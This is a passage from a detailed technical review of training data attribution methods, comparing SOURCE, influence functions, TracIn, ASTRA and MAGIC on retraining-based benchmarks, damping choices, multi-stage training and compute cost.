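Bae and colleagues found that scores rose with more retrainings per subset, especially for TRAK, influence functions and SOURCE, so they used as many as was feasible. The noise lowers all methods' expected scores by about the same proportion, which preserves their ranking on average. But it makes scores hard to compare across tasks. GPT-2 had 5 retrainings per subset and Concrete had 100, so a lower score on GPT-2 would not necessarily mean that the method predicts language models less well.

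Noise also limits attribution methods that rely only on retraining. On FashionMNIST, Bae and colleagues trained 512 models on random halves of the data and estimated each image's effect by comparing the models trained on it with the rest. These estimates reached an LDS of only 0.11, lower than TracIn's.

The same reasoning explains why scores fall sharply when only one example is removed. If $N$ examples have independent effects of similar size, the variance between random halves is about $N/4$ times the variance between single removals. The FashionMNIST task has about 6,000 images, so the ratio is about 1,500. With 10 retrainings and the same noise as before, a perfect method's expected correlation would drop from 0.71 to about 0.03.

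An experiment on linear models supports this explanation. Bae and colleagues solved linear and logistic regression problems to the exact optimum, so retraining gave the same result every time. Influence functions scored highly when a single example was removed, and their scores fell as more examples were removed. The low scores for neural networks are therefore weak evidence against the attribution methods. With such low scores, however, these experiments also cannot confirm that SOURCE predicts the effect of any one example on a network, which is the quantity it estimates.

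### Ranking and size of effect

The LDS is a rank correlation, so it stays the same under any strictly increasing transformation of the predictions, as *Tensor Network Datamodels for Training Data Attribution* (2026) notes. For example, a method that predicts drops in the margin of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3 gets a perfect score if the actual drops are 1, 2 and 30.

*Understanding What TRAK Gets Right and Wrong* (2026) examines TRAK's approximations one at a time on CIFAR-10. Replacing the model with a linear approximation visibly distorted the sizes of the estimated effects, but the estimates stayed aligned with the true ones. A developer could still use such scores to find the examples that matter most, but could not rely on the predicted sizes to tell whether removing those examples would lower the margin enough to change a prediction. The removal test comes closer to answering this question because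 it counts real changes in predictions, but it uses the scores only to choose which examples to remove.

The LDS also assumes that the effects of examples add up. *Tensor Network Datamodels for Training Data Attribution* measures how much this assumption can reduce accuracy. It uses models that take a whole subset as input and learn to predict the result of retraining on it, so they can represent interactions between examples. In one experiment, such a model's direct predictions had a rank correlation of 0.738 with the actual results, compared with 0.386 for sums of individual scores derived from the same model. SOURCE gives each example a single fixed score, so it cannot represent interactions such as those between duplicate images.

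## Retraining tests on underconverged models and changing data

Influence functions should do reasonably well on a model trained on one dataset to a normal stopping point. Bae and colleagues therefore ran four more tests in conditions where SOURCE should in theory have a clearer advantage. Two of the tests stopped training after three passes over partly corrupted data, and the other two changed the dataset partway through training. They also varied the length of training for linear models, which makes it easier to see where SOURCE's advantage comes from.

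### Short training on corrupted data

When some labels are wrong, developers have good reason to stop training early, because a network that trains for long enough will memorise the errors. Bae and colleagues created this situation by corrupting 30% of the training data in Concrete and FashionMNIST. They replaced the Concrete targets with random numbers that had the same mean and variance as the real ones, and gave the FashionMNIST images random new labels. They trained three-layer networks for three passes over the data instead of 20 and saved a checkpoint after each pass. SOURCE used three segments with one checkpoint each, and TracIn used the same three checkpoints.

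On FashionMNIST, three passes amount to about 290 steps. The learning rate was 0.01, or 0.1 after adjusting for momentum, so the rates sum to about 29, a twentieth of the total in the full-length run on clean data. At the end of training, more than 1% of a displacement from the first step remains in directions with curvature below about 0.16, compared with below about 0.008 in the full-length run.

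TracIn scored higher than influence functions on both tasks, although it had done worse on models trained close to convergence. SOURCE scored highest, and even with a single model it typically outperformed the ten-model versions of the other methods. Bae and colleagues report these scores only in charts.

The segment term $F_r$ may explain why TracIn and influence functions swapped ranks. The table compares the weight each method gives to a training gradient when the learning rates sum to 29, assuming that gradients and curvature stay constant during the run.

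| Curvature | Correct weight, $F_r$ | TracIn | Influence function, undamped | Influence function, $\lambda=1/29$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 | 29 | 1 | 0.97 |
| 0.1 | 9.5 | 29 | 10 | 7.4 |
| 0.01 | 25.2 | 29 | 100 | 22.5 |
| 0.001 | 28.6 | 29 | 1,000 | 28.2 |

TracIn's weights are almost exact in flat directions and much too large in steep ones. An undamped influence function is more accurate in steep directions, but its error grows without limit as the curvature falls. At a curvature of 0.001, its weight is 35 times too large in the short run and about 2.3 times too large in the full-length run. Neural networks usually have far more flat directions than steep ones, so a short run favours TracIn.

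The corrupted labels probably made influence functions perform even worse. A network that has not yet memorised a wrong label still has a large gradient on that example at the final checkpoint, and the inflated weights then magnify it. Averaging over ten models doesn't fix this, because every model gives too much weight to the same kind of direction.

The last column of the table shows how much of the error comes from the choice of damping. With $\lambda=1/29$, the influence function is within about a quarter of the correct weight at every curvature. Bae and colleagues used almost no damping, so their result shows that ignoring the length of training does serious harm on an underconverged model, but it doesn't show that fixing this requires segments. Wang and colleagues reran the corrupted FashionMNIST task in 2025, and their results are relevant to that question.

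The tests also changed more than the length of training. The corrupted tasks had noisier data, and the FashionMNIST network was trained with a lower learning rate and less weight decay too. Comparing scores on these tasks with scores on clean data therefore cannot isolate the effect of stopping early.

The single-model result matters to users because SOURCE needs less computation. With three checkpoints, it takes three passes over the data for training and nine for attribution, or 12 in total. Influence functions with ten models take 60, since each model needs three passes for training and three for attribution. SOURCE therefore typically gave better predictions with about a fifth of the computation, assuming all passes take similar amounts.

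### Linear models trained for different lengths

Linear models avoid most of the complications. Bae and colleagues trained linear regression on Concrete and logistic regression on Diabetes, a dataset for predicting the onset of diabetes from medical measurements. Both models have convex losses, so different runs cannot end up in separate minima. Their Gauss-Newton Hessian also equals the true Hessian. In linear regression, the curvature does not depend on the parameters, so it does not change during training.

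For models trained for three passes over the data, SOURCE had a higher LDS than influence functions and TracIn on both tasks, whatever share of the data the subsets contained. Bae and colleagues then varied the number of passes, using subsets that contained 90% of the data and retraining the comparison models for the same number of passes each time. SOURCE's lead over influence functions was largest after a few passes and shrank as training continued. As with the corrupted datasets, they give the results only in charts.

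The length of training affects the LDS because it can change the order of the scores as well as their size. Suppose the query gradient is 1 along two directions with curvatures of 1 and 0.01. Example A has a gradient of 1 along the steep direction, and example B has a gradient of 0.05 along the flat one. An undamped influence function gives A a score of 1 and B a score of 5. If the learning rates add up to only 10, the correct scores are 1.0 for A and 0.48 for B. B overtakes A once the sum passes about 22, and its score reaches 3.2 at a sum of 100. The influence function therefore ranks the two examples incorrectly early in training and correctly later, which matches the pattern in the epoch experiment.

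SOURCE used only one segment in these tests, so its lead must come from its implied damping and its averaging over the run. The experiment is good evidence that an attribution method should account for how long the model trained, but not that it should divide the run into segments. An influence function with damping set to $1/(\bar\eta K)$ might have done nearly as well, but Bae and colleagues did not include one in the comparison.

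### Two training stages

Segments have a clearer purpose when the dataset changes during training. Bae and colleagues tested this case on RotatedMNIST and on PACS, which has images of the same kinds of object in four styles. In both tests, the model trained on several versions of the data and then on a new one.

| | RotatedMNIST | PACS |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Three-layer network | ResNet-50, starting from pretrained weights |
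| First stage | Digits rotated by 0, 15, 45 and 60 degrees, 20 passes | Cartoons, photos and sketches, 30 passes |
| Second stage | Digits rotated by 30 degrees, 10 passes | Art paintings, 10 passes |
| Learning rate | 0.1 | 0.0001 |

The methods scored training images from the first stage, using test images from the second stage as queries. SOURCE used two segments, with the boundary at the change of dataset. Bae and colleagues retrained 20 times on each of 100 subsets, for a total of 2,000 runs per dataset.

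SOURCE had the highest LDS on both tasks, with one model and with ten. As in the short-training tests, SOURCE with one model typically outperformed the other methods with ensembles. These results also appear only in charts. SOURCE also did best in the removal test on RotatedMNIST.

The second stage could erase far more of an earlier displacement on RotatedMNIST than on PACS. Adjusted for momentum, the learning rate is 1.0 on RotatedMNIST and 0.001 on PACS. On RotatedMNIST, 100 steps at that rate shrink a displacement to under 1% of its size along a direction with a curvature of 0.05. PACS contains about 2,000 art paintings, so ten passes in batches of 128 take at most 160 steps, and the learning rates over those steps add up to about 0.16. Along a direction with a curvature of 1, 85% of the displacement would remain. It would fall to 1% only where the curvature was about 29 or more.

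PACS may be as much a test of short training as of changing data. The first stage has at most about 1,900 steps, so its learning rates add up to about 1.9. At a curvature of 0.01, an undamped influence function gives a weight of 100, where the correct weight is about 1.9. SOURCE would therefore have an advantage on this task even if the second stage had erased nothing.

RotatedMNIST is the better test of whether a method can identify which early effects survive, but its angles make this somewhat easier. The queries are rotated by 30 degrees, which lies between two of the first-stage angles, 15 and 45 degrees. Digits rotated by those angles look much like the queries, so their effects are more likely to survive than those of unrelated data. Bae and colleagues tested only this ordering of the angles.

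### The pooled baseline

Influence functions and TRAK cannot represent separate stages, so Bae and colleagues pooled the two datasets for these methods. The comparison is fair in the sense that someone with an ordinary implementation would probably do the same, but neither method has a theoretical justification in this setting.

Pooling averages the curvature of the two datasets, so it loses track of which one came last. On RotatedMNIST, four of the five angles belong to the first stage. If each angle has the same number of images, the pooled curvature is 80% that of the first dataset and 20% that of the second. Consider two directions, and suppose that the learning rates add up to 10 in each stage:

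| Curvature in stage one | Curvature in stage two | Pooled curvature | Pooled influence-function weight | First-stage effect that survives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1 | 0.208 | 4.8 | 0.0004 |
| 1 | 0.01 | 0.802 | 1.2 | 0.90 |

The pooled influence function gives the direction in the first row nearly four times as much weight as the other, even though the second stage has erased almost all of the effect in that first direction. The surviving effect is almost entirely in the other direction. No constant damping can reverse this order, because the pooled curvature is lower in the first row.

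Pooling also computes the gradients of first-stage images at the final checkpoint. By then the model may have forgotten some of those images, so their gradients may be much larger than they were at the end of the first stage. These gradients describe how training on the images again would change the final model, whereas the test concerns what the model learned from them earlier.

A simple alternative that avoids both problems would take the training gradients and curvature from the end of the first stage and the query gradient from the end of the second, and assume that the second stage erased none of the first stage's effect. With suitable damping, this could work well on PACS, where the second stage was very gentle, but it should do worse on RotatedMNIST. Comparing it with SOURCE would show how much of SOURCE's advantage comes from modelling the second stage and how much from using the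 right checkpoint for the first.

### Multi-stage influence functions

Four years before SOURCE, *Multi-Stage Influence Function* (Chen, Si and colleagues, 2020) extended influence functions to two stages. It traced the predictions of fine-tuned models back to their pretraining data, whether fine-tuning kept the pretrained embeddings fixed or updated them. *Scalable Multi-Stage Influence Function for Large Language Models via Eigenvalue-Corrected Kronecker-Factored Parameterization* (Bao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) adapted the idea to language models in which fine-tuning changes all the weights. It used EK-FAC for the curvature, as SOURCE does, and applied the method to a model with about three billion parameters.

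Their method assumes that fine-tuning minimises its own loss plus a penalty, $\tfrac{\alpha}{2}\lVert\theta-\theta_1\rVert^2$, for moving away from the parameters $\theta_1$ at the end of pretraining. If removing a pretraining example shifts $\theta_1$, the penalty pulls the fine-tuned parameters $\theta_2$ some way in the same direction. Differentiating through both minima gives the score

$$\tau_{\text{MS}}(z_q,z_m)=\nabla_\theta f(z_q,\theta_2)^\top\,(H_2+\alpha I)^{-1}\,H_1^{-1}\,\nabla_\theta\mathcal L(z_m,\theta_1),$$

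where $H_1$ and $H_2$ are the Hessians at the end of each stage. The formula leaves out a constant factor of $\alpha$, which does not affect the ranking.

This has the same structure as SOURCE's two-stage term, $\bar S_2\bar r_1$. The inverse of $H_1$ takes the place of the first segment's response, and the factor with $H_2$ takes the place of the share that survives the second stage. Along a direction with curvature $\sigma$, that share is $\alpha/(\sigma+\alpha)$ instead of $\exp(-\bar\eta_2K_2\sigma)$. The two agree closely in flat directions if $\alpha=1/(\bar\eta_2K_2)$. With learning rates that add up to 10, and so $\alpha=0.1$, the shares are:

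| Curvature in stage two | SOURCE | Multi-stage influence function |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.90 | 0.91 |
| 0.1 | 0.37 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 0.00005 | 0.09 |

The multi-stage formula leaves too much of an early effect in steep directions, but it is much more accurate than pooling. If two directions have curvatures of 0.01 and 1 in both stages, the formula can weight the flat direction up to 10,000 times as heavily as the steep one, because it divides by the curvature twice. In the earlier two-stage example, this ratio was at most 100 for an ordinary influence function and more than 100,000 for SOURCE.

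The weak point of the multi-stage method is $\alpha$, because the real fine-tuning run had no such penalty. Bao and colleagues absorbed $\alpha$ into the second-stage damping, which they set to at most 0.0001. To justify assuming that fine-tuning stays close to the pretrained weights, they measured how far two fine-tuned models were from their pretrained versions, and found a distance of at most 8% of the size of the pretrained weights. For BLOOMZ-560m, the penalty would have added only 0.018 to a final training loss of 1.61. These results show that such a penalty is compatible with the fine-tuned model, but not that it preserves the right amount of each early effect. SOURCE calculates that amount from the learning rate and the number of steps.

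Bao and colleagues tested their method on fact tracing. They asked BLOOMZ-560m questions such as where a person was born, and checked how highly each method ranked sentences that state the answer. With damping of 0.000001 or less, the multi-stage score did better than an ordinary influence function, gradient dot products, representation similarity and a keyword search. At 0.0001, it was hardly better than the influence function or the dot products. Even the best results were far from perfect retrieval.

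The fact-tracing result is a different kind of evidence from the LDS, because nobody retrained the model without the sentences. The model may have learned a fact from text other than the sentence that states it. Bae and colleagues similarly say of such tests that a method may predict the results of retraining better without retrieving facts better. The multi-stage score's success at fact tracing is therefore weak evidence of how it would have done on RotatedMNIST or PACS.

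Neither group compared the two methods in its experiments. Bae and colleagues used the pooled version as their influence-function baseline, not the formula from 2020. Bao and colleagues wanted to compare their method with SOURCE, which they describe as naturally suited to multi-stage training, but could not obtain an implementation. One is now available in Bergson. On the two sequential tasks, SOURCE has so far been shown to outperform only methods that treat both stages as one, and no one has yet compared it with Bao and colleagues' method on retrained models.

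### Gradual change and pretraining

RotatedMNIST and PACS each have one abrupt change at a known step. Only the appearance of the images changes, while the labels and training objective stay the same. The larger of the two models, ResNet-50, has about 25 million parameters. It started from pretrained weights, so PACS involves three stages, and the test leaves out the pretraining images.

The queries measure only how first-stage data affected performance on second-stage images. A developer whose model got worse at an old task after fine-tuning would need to know how second-stage examples affected performance on first-stage queries. SOURCE can calculate this from its last segment, but neither sequential test measures how accurately.

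Bae and colleagues did not experiment with a dataset that changes gradually or with a curriculum, in which the mix of examples follows a plan, such as from easy to hard. The formula could be adapted to either. Its factor of $1/N$ assumes that every example in a segment is equally likely to appear at each step. For a curriculum, one could replace this factor with the rate at which each example appears in each segment. Choosing the segment boundaries is harder, because the data have no obvious breaks and a segment that spans a large change will average over it.

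Language-model pretraining adds a further difficulty when each passage appears only once. Suppose a segment has 100 steps at a learning rate of 0.1, and a direction has a curvature of 0.5. By the end of the segment, less than 1% of the effect of a passage from the first step remains, while the effect of one from the last step is intact. SOURCE assigns both passages the average, about 20%. This is a sensible estimate if the order was random and the aim is to predict an average over possible runs, but a poor one if a curriculum fixed the order or if the aim is to explain the particular model that training produced. Cutting the segment into ten would reduce the difference within each piece to less than a factor of two, but would require at least ten checkpoints where one might have been enough.

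Bae and colleagues warn that gradients and curvature may change drastically while a large transformer is being pretrained. Neither their experiments nor the GPT-2 test that Quirke and colleagues ran with Bergson measured SOURCE's accuracy over a full pretraining run.

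## Component tests of what produces the gain and what it costs

SOURCE outperformed influence functions in the 2024 experiments, possibly because it divides the training run into segments, because it averages over checkpoints, or simply because its damping was better. Each extra segment or checkpoint adds computation, but a better damping value does not. Errors in EK-FAC, which both methods relied on, may also have lowered both scores.

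### The damping confound

In 2024, Bae and colleagues set the damping for influence functions to $10^{-8}$. In 2025, Wang and colleagues, two of whom had also worked on SOURCE, revisited seven of the tasks with a fairer baseline. They calculated SOURCE's implied damping, $1/(\bar\eta_\ell K_\ell)$, for each of three segments and used the average for influence functions. The averages ranged from 0.00091 on Parkinsons to 0.10 on the corrupted, short-trained FashionMNIST task, which is 91,000 to 10 million times the 2024 value.

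The difference is clearest on the standard FashionMNIST task, where the momentum-adjusted learning rates sum to 576 over 1,920 steps. The table compares the weight each baseline gives to a training gradient with the correct weight for the whole run, assuming constant gradients and curvature.

| Curvature | Correct weight, $F_r$ | 2024 baseline, $\lambda=10^{-8}$ | 2025 baseline, $\lambda=0.0052$ | Whole-run damping, $\lambda=1/576$ |
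|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 10 | 10 | 9.5 | 9.8 |
| 0.01 | 99.7 | 100 | 66 | 85 |
| 0.001 | 438 | 1,000 | 161 | 366 |
| 0.0001 | 560 | 10,000 | 189 | 545 |

The 2024 baseline is accurate down to a curvature of 0.01 but gives the flattest directions far too much weight. The 2025 baseline gives them about a third of the correct weight, because its damping suits a segment of 640 steps while the influence function has to cover all 1,920.

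Rankings depend only on relative weights. A direction with curvature 0.0001 should get 56 times the weight of one with curvature 0.1. The 2024 baseline makes this ratio 1,000, the 2025 baseline makes it 20, and damping based on the whole run makes it 55. The 2025 comparison is much fairer than the 2024 one, but it still puts influence functions at a small, avoidable disadvantage.

Very light damping may also hurt the LDS in particular, because weights in the thousands or millions are likely to produce outlying scores. Wang and colleagues point out that a single outlying score can spoil the sums the LDS relies on.

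It is harder to establish how much of SOURCE's lead over influence functions disappears with better damping, because neither the 2024 nor the 2025 paper gives a number for the gap at matched damping. In the 2024 results for FashionMNIST, SOURCE led by 0.16 with one model and by 0.08 with ten. Wang and colleagues show the corresponding 2025 scores only in a bar chart, and their text compares ways of computing the inverse Hessian, not SOURCE with influence functions.

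Comparing scores between the papers would not fill this gap, because the experiments differ. Wang and colleagues retrained 50 times on each FashionMNIST subset instead of 10, which raises every method's score by reducing noise. If the variance between runs is ten times the variance between subsets, as in the earlier example, the highest achievable correlation rises from 0.71 to 0.91. Their CIFAR-10 task is also much smaller, with 3,072 images and 150 training steps, compared with about 2,450 steps in the 2024 paper.

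Better damping should help influence functions most on the corrupted FashionMNIST task. Wang and colleagues included both methods there but again printed no scores. With $\lambda=0.10$, an influence function gives a direction of curvature 0.001 a weight of 9.9. The correct weight is 28.4, and the 2024 baseline gave 1,000. The damping removes most of this error, so any lead SOURCE keeps on this task is better evidence that segments and averaging help than its 2024 lead was.

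Damping is unlikely to explain the whole gain, because SOURCE typically scored higher with three segments than with one in the 2024 tests. Both versions set damping by the same formula, so the improvement must come from tracking changes during the run. The gain of one-segment SOURCE over influence functions is harder to explain, because one-segment SOURCE both improves the damping and averages over checkpoints. Testing an influence function with $\lambda=1/(\bar\eta K)$ for the whole run would separate these two effects without extra computation.

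### Removing the curvature or simplifying the averages

Two variants in the 2024 paper change other parts of the method. HYDRA, an unrolling method from 2021, sets the Hessian to zero at every training step. Each step's Jacobian is then the identity matrix, so displacements never shrink. The score reduces to the dot product of the final query gradient with the sum of learning rate times gradient over the run.

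On FashionMNIST, HYDRA's LDS was 0.16 with one model and 0.17 with ten. Influence functions, which use curvature but ignore the training path, scored 0.30 with one model, and SOURCE, which uses both, scored 0.46. Using the training path therefore helps little on this task without curvature. HYDRA gives every direction a weight of 576, which is nearly right where the curvature is 0.0001 but 576 times too large where it is 1. Averaging over models barely helps because the same error occurs in each one.

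HYDRA averages gradients over far more points in training than SOURCE does, but it still scored below TracIn. Averaging over checkpoints therefore can't produce SOURCE's score by itself, though it may improve a method that already accounts for curvature.

Fast-SOURCE, which averages the checkpoints' parameters within each segment, scored 0.42 with one model and 0.48 with ten. With one model, it kept three quarters of SOURCE's lead over influence functions with about half the computation. With ten models, it kept only 0.03 of the 0.08 lead, a difference small enough for sampling error to matter. The two methods use the same segments and implied damping, so computing gradients and curvature separately at each checkpoint adds only 0.04 to 0.05.

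### ASTRA: a more accurate inverse

Wang and colleagues developed ASTRA (EKFAC-Accelerated Neumann Series Iterations for TRaining Data Attribution) to correct the errors in EK-FAC. It starts from EK-FAC and improves on it with an iterative solver.

The quantity to compute is $x=(H+\lambda I)^{-1}v$, where $H$ is the Gauss-Newton Hessian and $v$ is the query gradient. The same $x$ minimises the quadratic function $\tfrac12x^\top(H+\lambda I)x-x^\top v$, so gradient descent can find it without ever forming or inverting $H$:

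$$x_{k+1}=x_k-\gamma\big[(\tilde H_k+\lambda I)\,x_k-v\big].$$

Here $\gamma$ is the solver's step size, and $\tilde H_k$ is an estimate of $H$ from a random batch of training examples. The solver needs only the product of $\tilde H_k$ with a vector, which software can compute directly from the network. Koh and Liang used this kind of solver in 2017. It doesn't rely on EK-FAC's assumptions, and in principle more iterations always bring its result closer to the right answer.

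The solver is slow in practice because the steepest direction limits the step size, and at that step size the flattest direction takes many iterations to converge. Suppose the curvatures are 10 and 0.001 and the damping is 0.01. The step size must be below about 0.1, so each iteration removes only 0.11% of the error in the flat direction. Reducing that error to 1% takes about 4,200 iterations, and the solver has to start again for the next query.

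ASTRA multiplies each correction by the damped inverse of the EK-FAC estimate $\hat H$:

$$x_{k+1}=x_k-\gamma\,(\hat H+\lambda I)^{-1}\big[(\tilde H_k+\lambda I)\,x_k-v\big].$$

This is called preconditioning, and it makes all directions converge at similar rates. Suppose EK-FAC estimates the curvature of the flat direction as 0.003 instead of 0.001. The correct weight is 90.9. Starting from zero with a step size of 1 and no batch noise, the first iteration gives the EK-FAC answer, 76.9, and the second gives 88.8. ASTRA starts from the EK-FAC answer, so all its iterations are used to correct the errors in that answer.

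Wang and colleagues compared the two solvers on four tasks. ASTRA usually converged in fewer than 200 iterations, while the plain solver was still making slow progress. ASTRA was also easier to tune. A step size of 0.01 worked for all four tasks, whereas the best step size for the plain solver ranged from 0.01 to 1, and its LDS was very sensitive to this setting.

The ASTRA paper applies ASTRA to SOURCE by using it to compute each segment's response to the example's gradient, $\bar r_\ell$, which requires one solve per segment. It keeps EK-FAC for $\bar S_\ell$, the share of a displacement that remains after the segment, because it found no evidence that a better estimate of $\bar S_\ell$ improved predictions.

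The shape of the exponential plausibly explains this. On FashionMNIST, for example, the learning rates in a segment add up to 192. If EK-FAC doubles a curvature of 0.1, the response falls by half, but the surviving share is practically zero either way. If it doubles a curvature of 0.0001, the share only falls from 0.98 to 0.96. Errors in $\bar S_\ell$ therefore matter mainly at intermediate curvatures. But none of the seven tasks had two training stages. When every example of interest comes from the first stage, the examples' entire scores pass through $\bar S_2$, so errors there could matter more.

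### What the better inverse bought

ASTRA raised the LDS for both influence functions and SOURCE in almost all settings. Wang and colleagues reported an LDS of around 0.5 for influence functions with ASTRA in many settings with one model, and often 0.6 after averaging over several. The EK-FAC and ASTRA versions of influence functions used the same damping in each comparison, so the improvement must come from the more accurate inverse.

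The largest improvement was on CIFAR-10 with ResNet-9, the convolutional network. Influence functions scored 0.25 with EK-FAC, while an ensemble with ASTRA reached 0.6. Wang and colleagues attribute much of this improvement to correcting EK-FAC's extra assumptions about convolutional layers. They do not state whether the 0.25 also comes from an ensemble, so averaging over models may account for part of the rise.

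This may help explain why SOURCE lost its lead on CIFAR-10 in 2024, also with a ResNet-9. If EK-FAC is the main limit on convolutional networks, modeling the training run in more detail will help little until the curvature estimate improves. This is only an inference, because the 2025 task used a smaller dataset and a shorter run.

ASTRA also made ensembling more useful, and on FashionMNIST the benefit of ASTRA was much clearer with an ensemble than with one model. The errors from EK-FAC are similar in every model, so averaging doesn't remove them, while errors from the randomness of training mostly average out. Suppose the shared error has a variance of 1 and the random error has a variance of 4. With one model, removing the shared error cuts the total variance from 5 to 4, or by a fifth. With ten models, it cuts the total from 1.4 to 0.4, or by more than two thirds. Random error may therefore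 hide the improvement from a better solver when it is tested on a single model.

### Why low-curvature directions matter

Wang and colleagues suspected that ASTRA's advantage came from flat directions, where the plain solver converges last. To test this on MNIST and FashionMNIST, they used EK-FAC's eigenvectors to define five nested sets of directions, from those with curvature above 0.1 to those with curvature above 0.00001. As each solver ran, they projected its current answer onto each set and measured the LDS of the resulting influence functions. They set the damping to 0.0001, low enough for flat directions to have a visible effect.

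Restricting the scores to steep directions lowered the LDS substantially. With the plain solver, the solution converged early along the steep directions, and the LDS kept rising long afterwards as the solution improved along progressively flatter ones. Much of the information that predicts the effect of retraining is therefore in directions along which the training loss barely changes. Some attribution methods discard these directions when they compress gradients, which probably lowers their accuracy.

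Stopping the solver too soon has a similar effect. After $J$ iterations with step size $\gamma$, the plain solver behaves as if it had extra damping of $1/(\gamma J)$, by the same argument that gives SOURCE its implied damping. On FashionMNIST the best step size in this test was 0.01, so 1,000 iterations add a damping of 0.1, a thousand times the intended value. Along a direction with curvature 0.001, the weight then drops from 909 to about 10.

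Wang and colleagues note that influence functions based on the plain solver have done poorly in several published comparisons, sometimes worse than a dot product of gradients. Heavy damping may be one reason. When the damping term $\lambda$ is much larger than the curvature, every direction gets nearly the same weight, $1/\lambda$, and the influence function is approximately that dot product multiplied by a constant.

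This finding complicates the case against the 2024 baseline. Influence functions in this test predicted best when they included flat directions at a damping well below the 0.0017 that the whole FashionMNIST run implies, which gives those directions too much weight. Moderate overweighting therefore seems to do less damage than leaving the directions out. But the widest set stopped at a curvature of 0.00001, where the weight was about 9,100. A damping of 0.00000001 allows weights of up to 100 million in even flatter directions. The test did not include those directions, and a small error in the estimated gradient or curvature there could swamp the rest of the score.

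### Scores against cost

The 2024 scores on FashionMNIST allow a comparison of the methods by compute. The table measures compute in units of one influence-function calculation with EK-FAC. All the figures are calculated from the number of passes over the data, not from measured running times. One influence-function calculation takes three passes and training a model takes 20, so each additional trained model adds about 6.7 units.

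| Method | LDS | Attribution | Nine extra trainings | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Influence functions, one model | 0.30 | 1 | – | 1 |
| Fast-SOURCE, one model | 0.42 | about 3 | – | about 3 |
| SOURCE, one model | 0.46 | about 6 | – | about 6 |
| Influence functions, ten models | 0.45 | 10 | 60 | 70 |
| Fast-SOURCE, ten models | 0.48 | about 30 | 60 | about 90 |
| SOURCE, ten models | 0.53 | about 60 | 60 | about 120 |

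Fast-SOURCE gives the largest gain per unit of added computation, raising the score by 0.12 for two more units. Moving from Fast-SOURCE to SOURCE adds 0.04 for another three. Ten-model influence functions match the score of single-model SOURCE but take nearly 12 times as much computation once training is included. Raising the score from 0.46 to 0.53 takes about 20 times as much computation as single-model SOURCE. The scores cover only one and ten models, so a smaller ensemble might achieve much of that gain with far less computation.

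The 0.30 in the top row comes from the baseline with almost no damping, and a better value of $\lambda$ would probably raise it without extra computation. Fast-SOURCE with a single segment takes about as much computation as an influence function, because it needs only one set of EK-FAC factors and one set of gradients, but it includes the implied damping and some averaging over the run. The tuned baseline and single-segment Fast-SOURCE would be the right starting points for measuring how much additional segments improve the results.

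The tradeoff between using more checkpoints and training more models depends on how long training takes. The GPT-2 fine-tuning run makes three passes over its data, so training another model takes about one unit of compute. Influence functions with ten models then take 19 units, about three times the six that SOURCE takes, rather than 12 times. Ensembling is most attractive for short fine-tuning runs and becomes less so as the number of passes grows.

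ASTRA, by contrast, runs its solver again for every query. The solver takes 200 iterations for most tasks and 300 for GPT-2. The number of iterations times the batch size gives the number of training examples processed per query, which the table lists as passes over the dataset. Each pass takes at least as much computation as computing gradients for the whole dataset.

| Task | Training examples | Extra passes per query, influence functions | Extra passes per query, SOURCE |
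|---|---|---|---|
| Concrete | 896 | 57 | 171 |
| FashionMNIST | 6,144 | 8.3 | 25 |
| CIFAR-10 | 3,072 | 8.3 | 25 |
| GPT-2 on WikiText-2 | 4,656 | 1.0 | 1.5 |

Wang and colleagues describe the solver's computation per query as small compared with the EK-FAC calculation. Measured in passes over the training data, this description doesn't fit their smaller datasets. An influence function needs three passes, which can be shared across many queries, while ASTRA adds more than eight for each FashionMNIST query, or over 800 for 100 queries. The description is reasonable for a larger dataset if the number of iterations stays the same. With a million training passages, the 4,800 that ASTRA processes for a GPT-2 query would be about half a percent of one pass.

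### Where to spend the computation

Ensembling, SOURCE and ASTRA each use more compute to reduce a different error, so none replaces the others. Influence functions assume that the retrained model would start from the original model's final parameters. Wang and colleagues suggest that ensembling helps with the error from this assumption, while SOURCE addresses the error from training that has not converged. ASTRA reduces the error in approximating the inverse Hessian. In most of the settings tested in 2025, this more accurate inverse also improved SOURCE.

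Fast-SOURCE or SOURCE is the sensible first choice for a developer who trained the model and kept its checkpoints, especially if training stopped early or the data changed partway through. Influence functions do not account for how long training lasted or which dataset came last, even with more models and a better solver. In the 2024 tests on models trained in these ways, SOURCE with one model typically outperformed influence functions with ten. If there are many queries, SOURCE has a further advantage over ASTRA because it can reuse its compute-heavy passes over the training data for all of them.

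A better solver suits users with a few important queries and a model trained close to convergence. It is most worthwhile for convolutional networks, where EK-FAC is least reliable, and for large datasets, where the solver adds little to the total computation. It also works with influence functions when only the final checkpoint is available, as with many published models, as long as the user has the training data.

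Training more models is worthwhile when training is short and the question is about the training procedure in general, such as which examples to drop before the next run. The averaged scores describe a typical model trained on that data. Someone investigating an odd prediction by one deployed model may care more about that particular run. A higher LDS from averaging would not necessarily mean a better explanation of that prediction, because the LDS compares the attribution method's predictions with averages over many retrainings.

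Setting the damping from the length of training should come before any of these, since it requires no extra computation. It requires the learning rates and the number of steps, which the publisher of a finished model may not have released. The alternative is to try several values and keep the one with the highest LDS, but that takes hundreds of retraining runs. *Taming Hyperparameter Sensitivity in Data Attribution* (Wang, Deng and colleagues, 2025) addresses the general problem of choosing such settings without retraining.

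## Independent reproduction and comparison with less approximate methods

Most of the accuracy results for SOURCE come from its developers or people who worked with them. In 2026, Quirke and colleagues, none of whom worked on the original paper, tested their Bergson library's implementation of SOURCE on a language model. They also tested MAGIC, which differentiates exactly through every training step. SOURCE predicted the results of retraining better than influence functions, but far less well than MAGIC.

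### The Bergson results

Quirke and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-2 on WikiText and measured its loss on 50 test passages. They then retrained 400 models with some of the training data removed and compared the resulting losses with each method's predictions.

| Method | LDS | Pearson correlation |
|---|---|---|
| MAGIC | 0.983 ± 0.005 | 0.979 ± 0.006 |
| SOURCE | 0.387 ± 0.039 | 0.431 ± 0.048 |
| Influence functions with EK-FAC | 0.257 ± 0.015 | 0.295 ± 0.016 |
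| TrackStar | 0.184 ± 0.015 | 0.206 ± 0.015 |

The 95% intervals come from resampling the 400 retrained models. They don't cover the variation from training the original model with a different seed.

SOURCE scores 0.13 higher than influence functions, a difference well outside the intervals. The squared Pearson correlations show that SOURCE accounts for about 19% of the variation between retrained models, influence functions for 9% and MAGIC for 96%. This is good independent evidence that SOURCE improves on influence functions when only one trained model is available. However, Quirke and colleagues do not report the damping they used for influence functions, and a better value might again close part of the gap.

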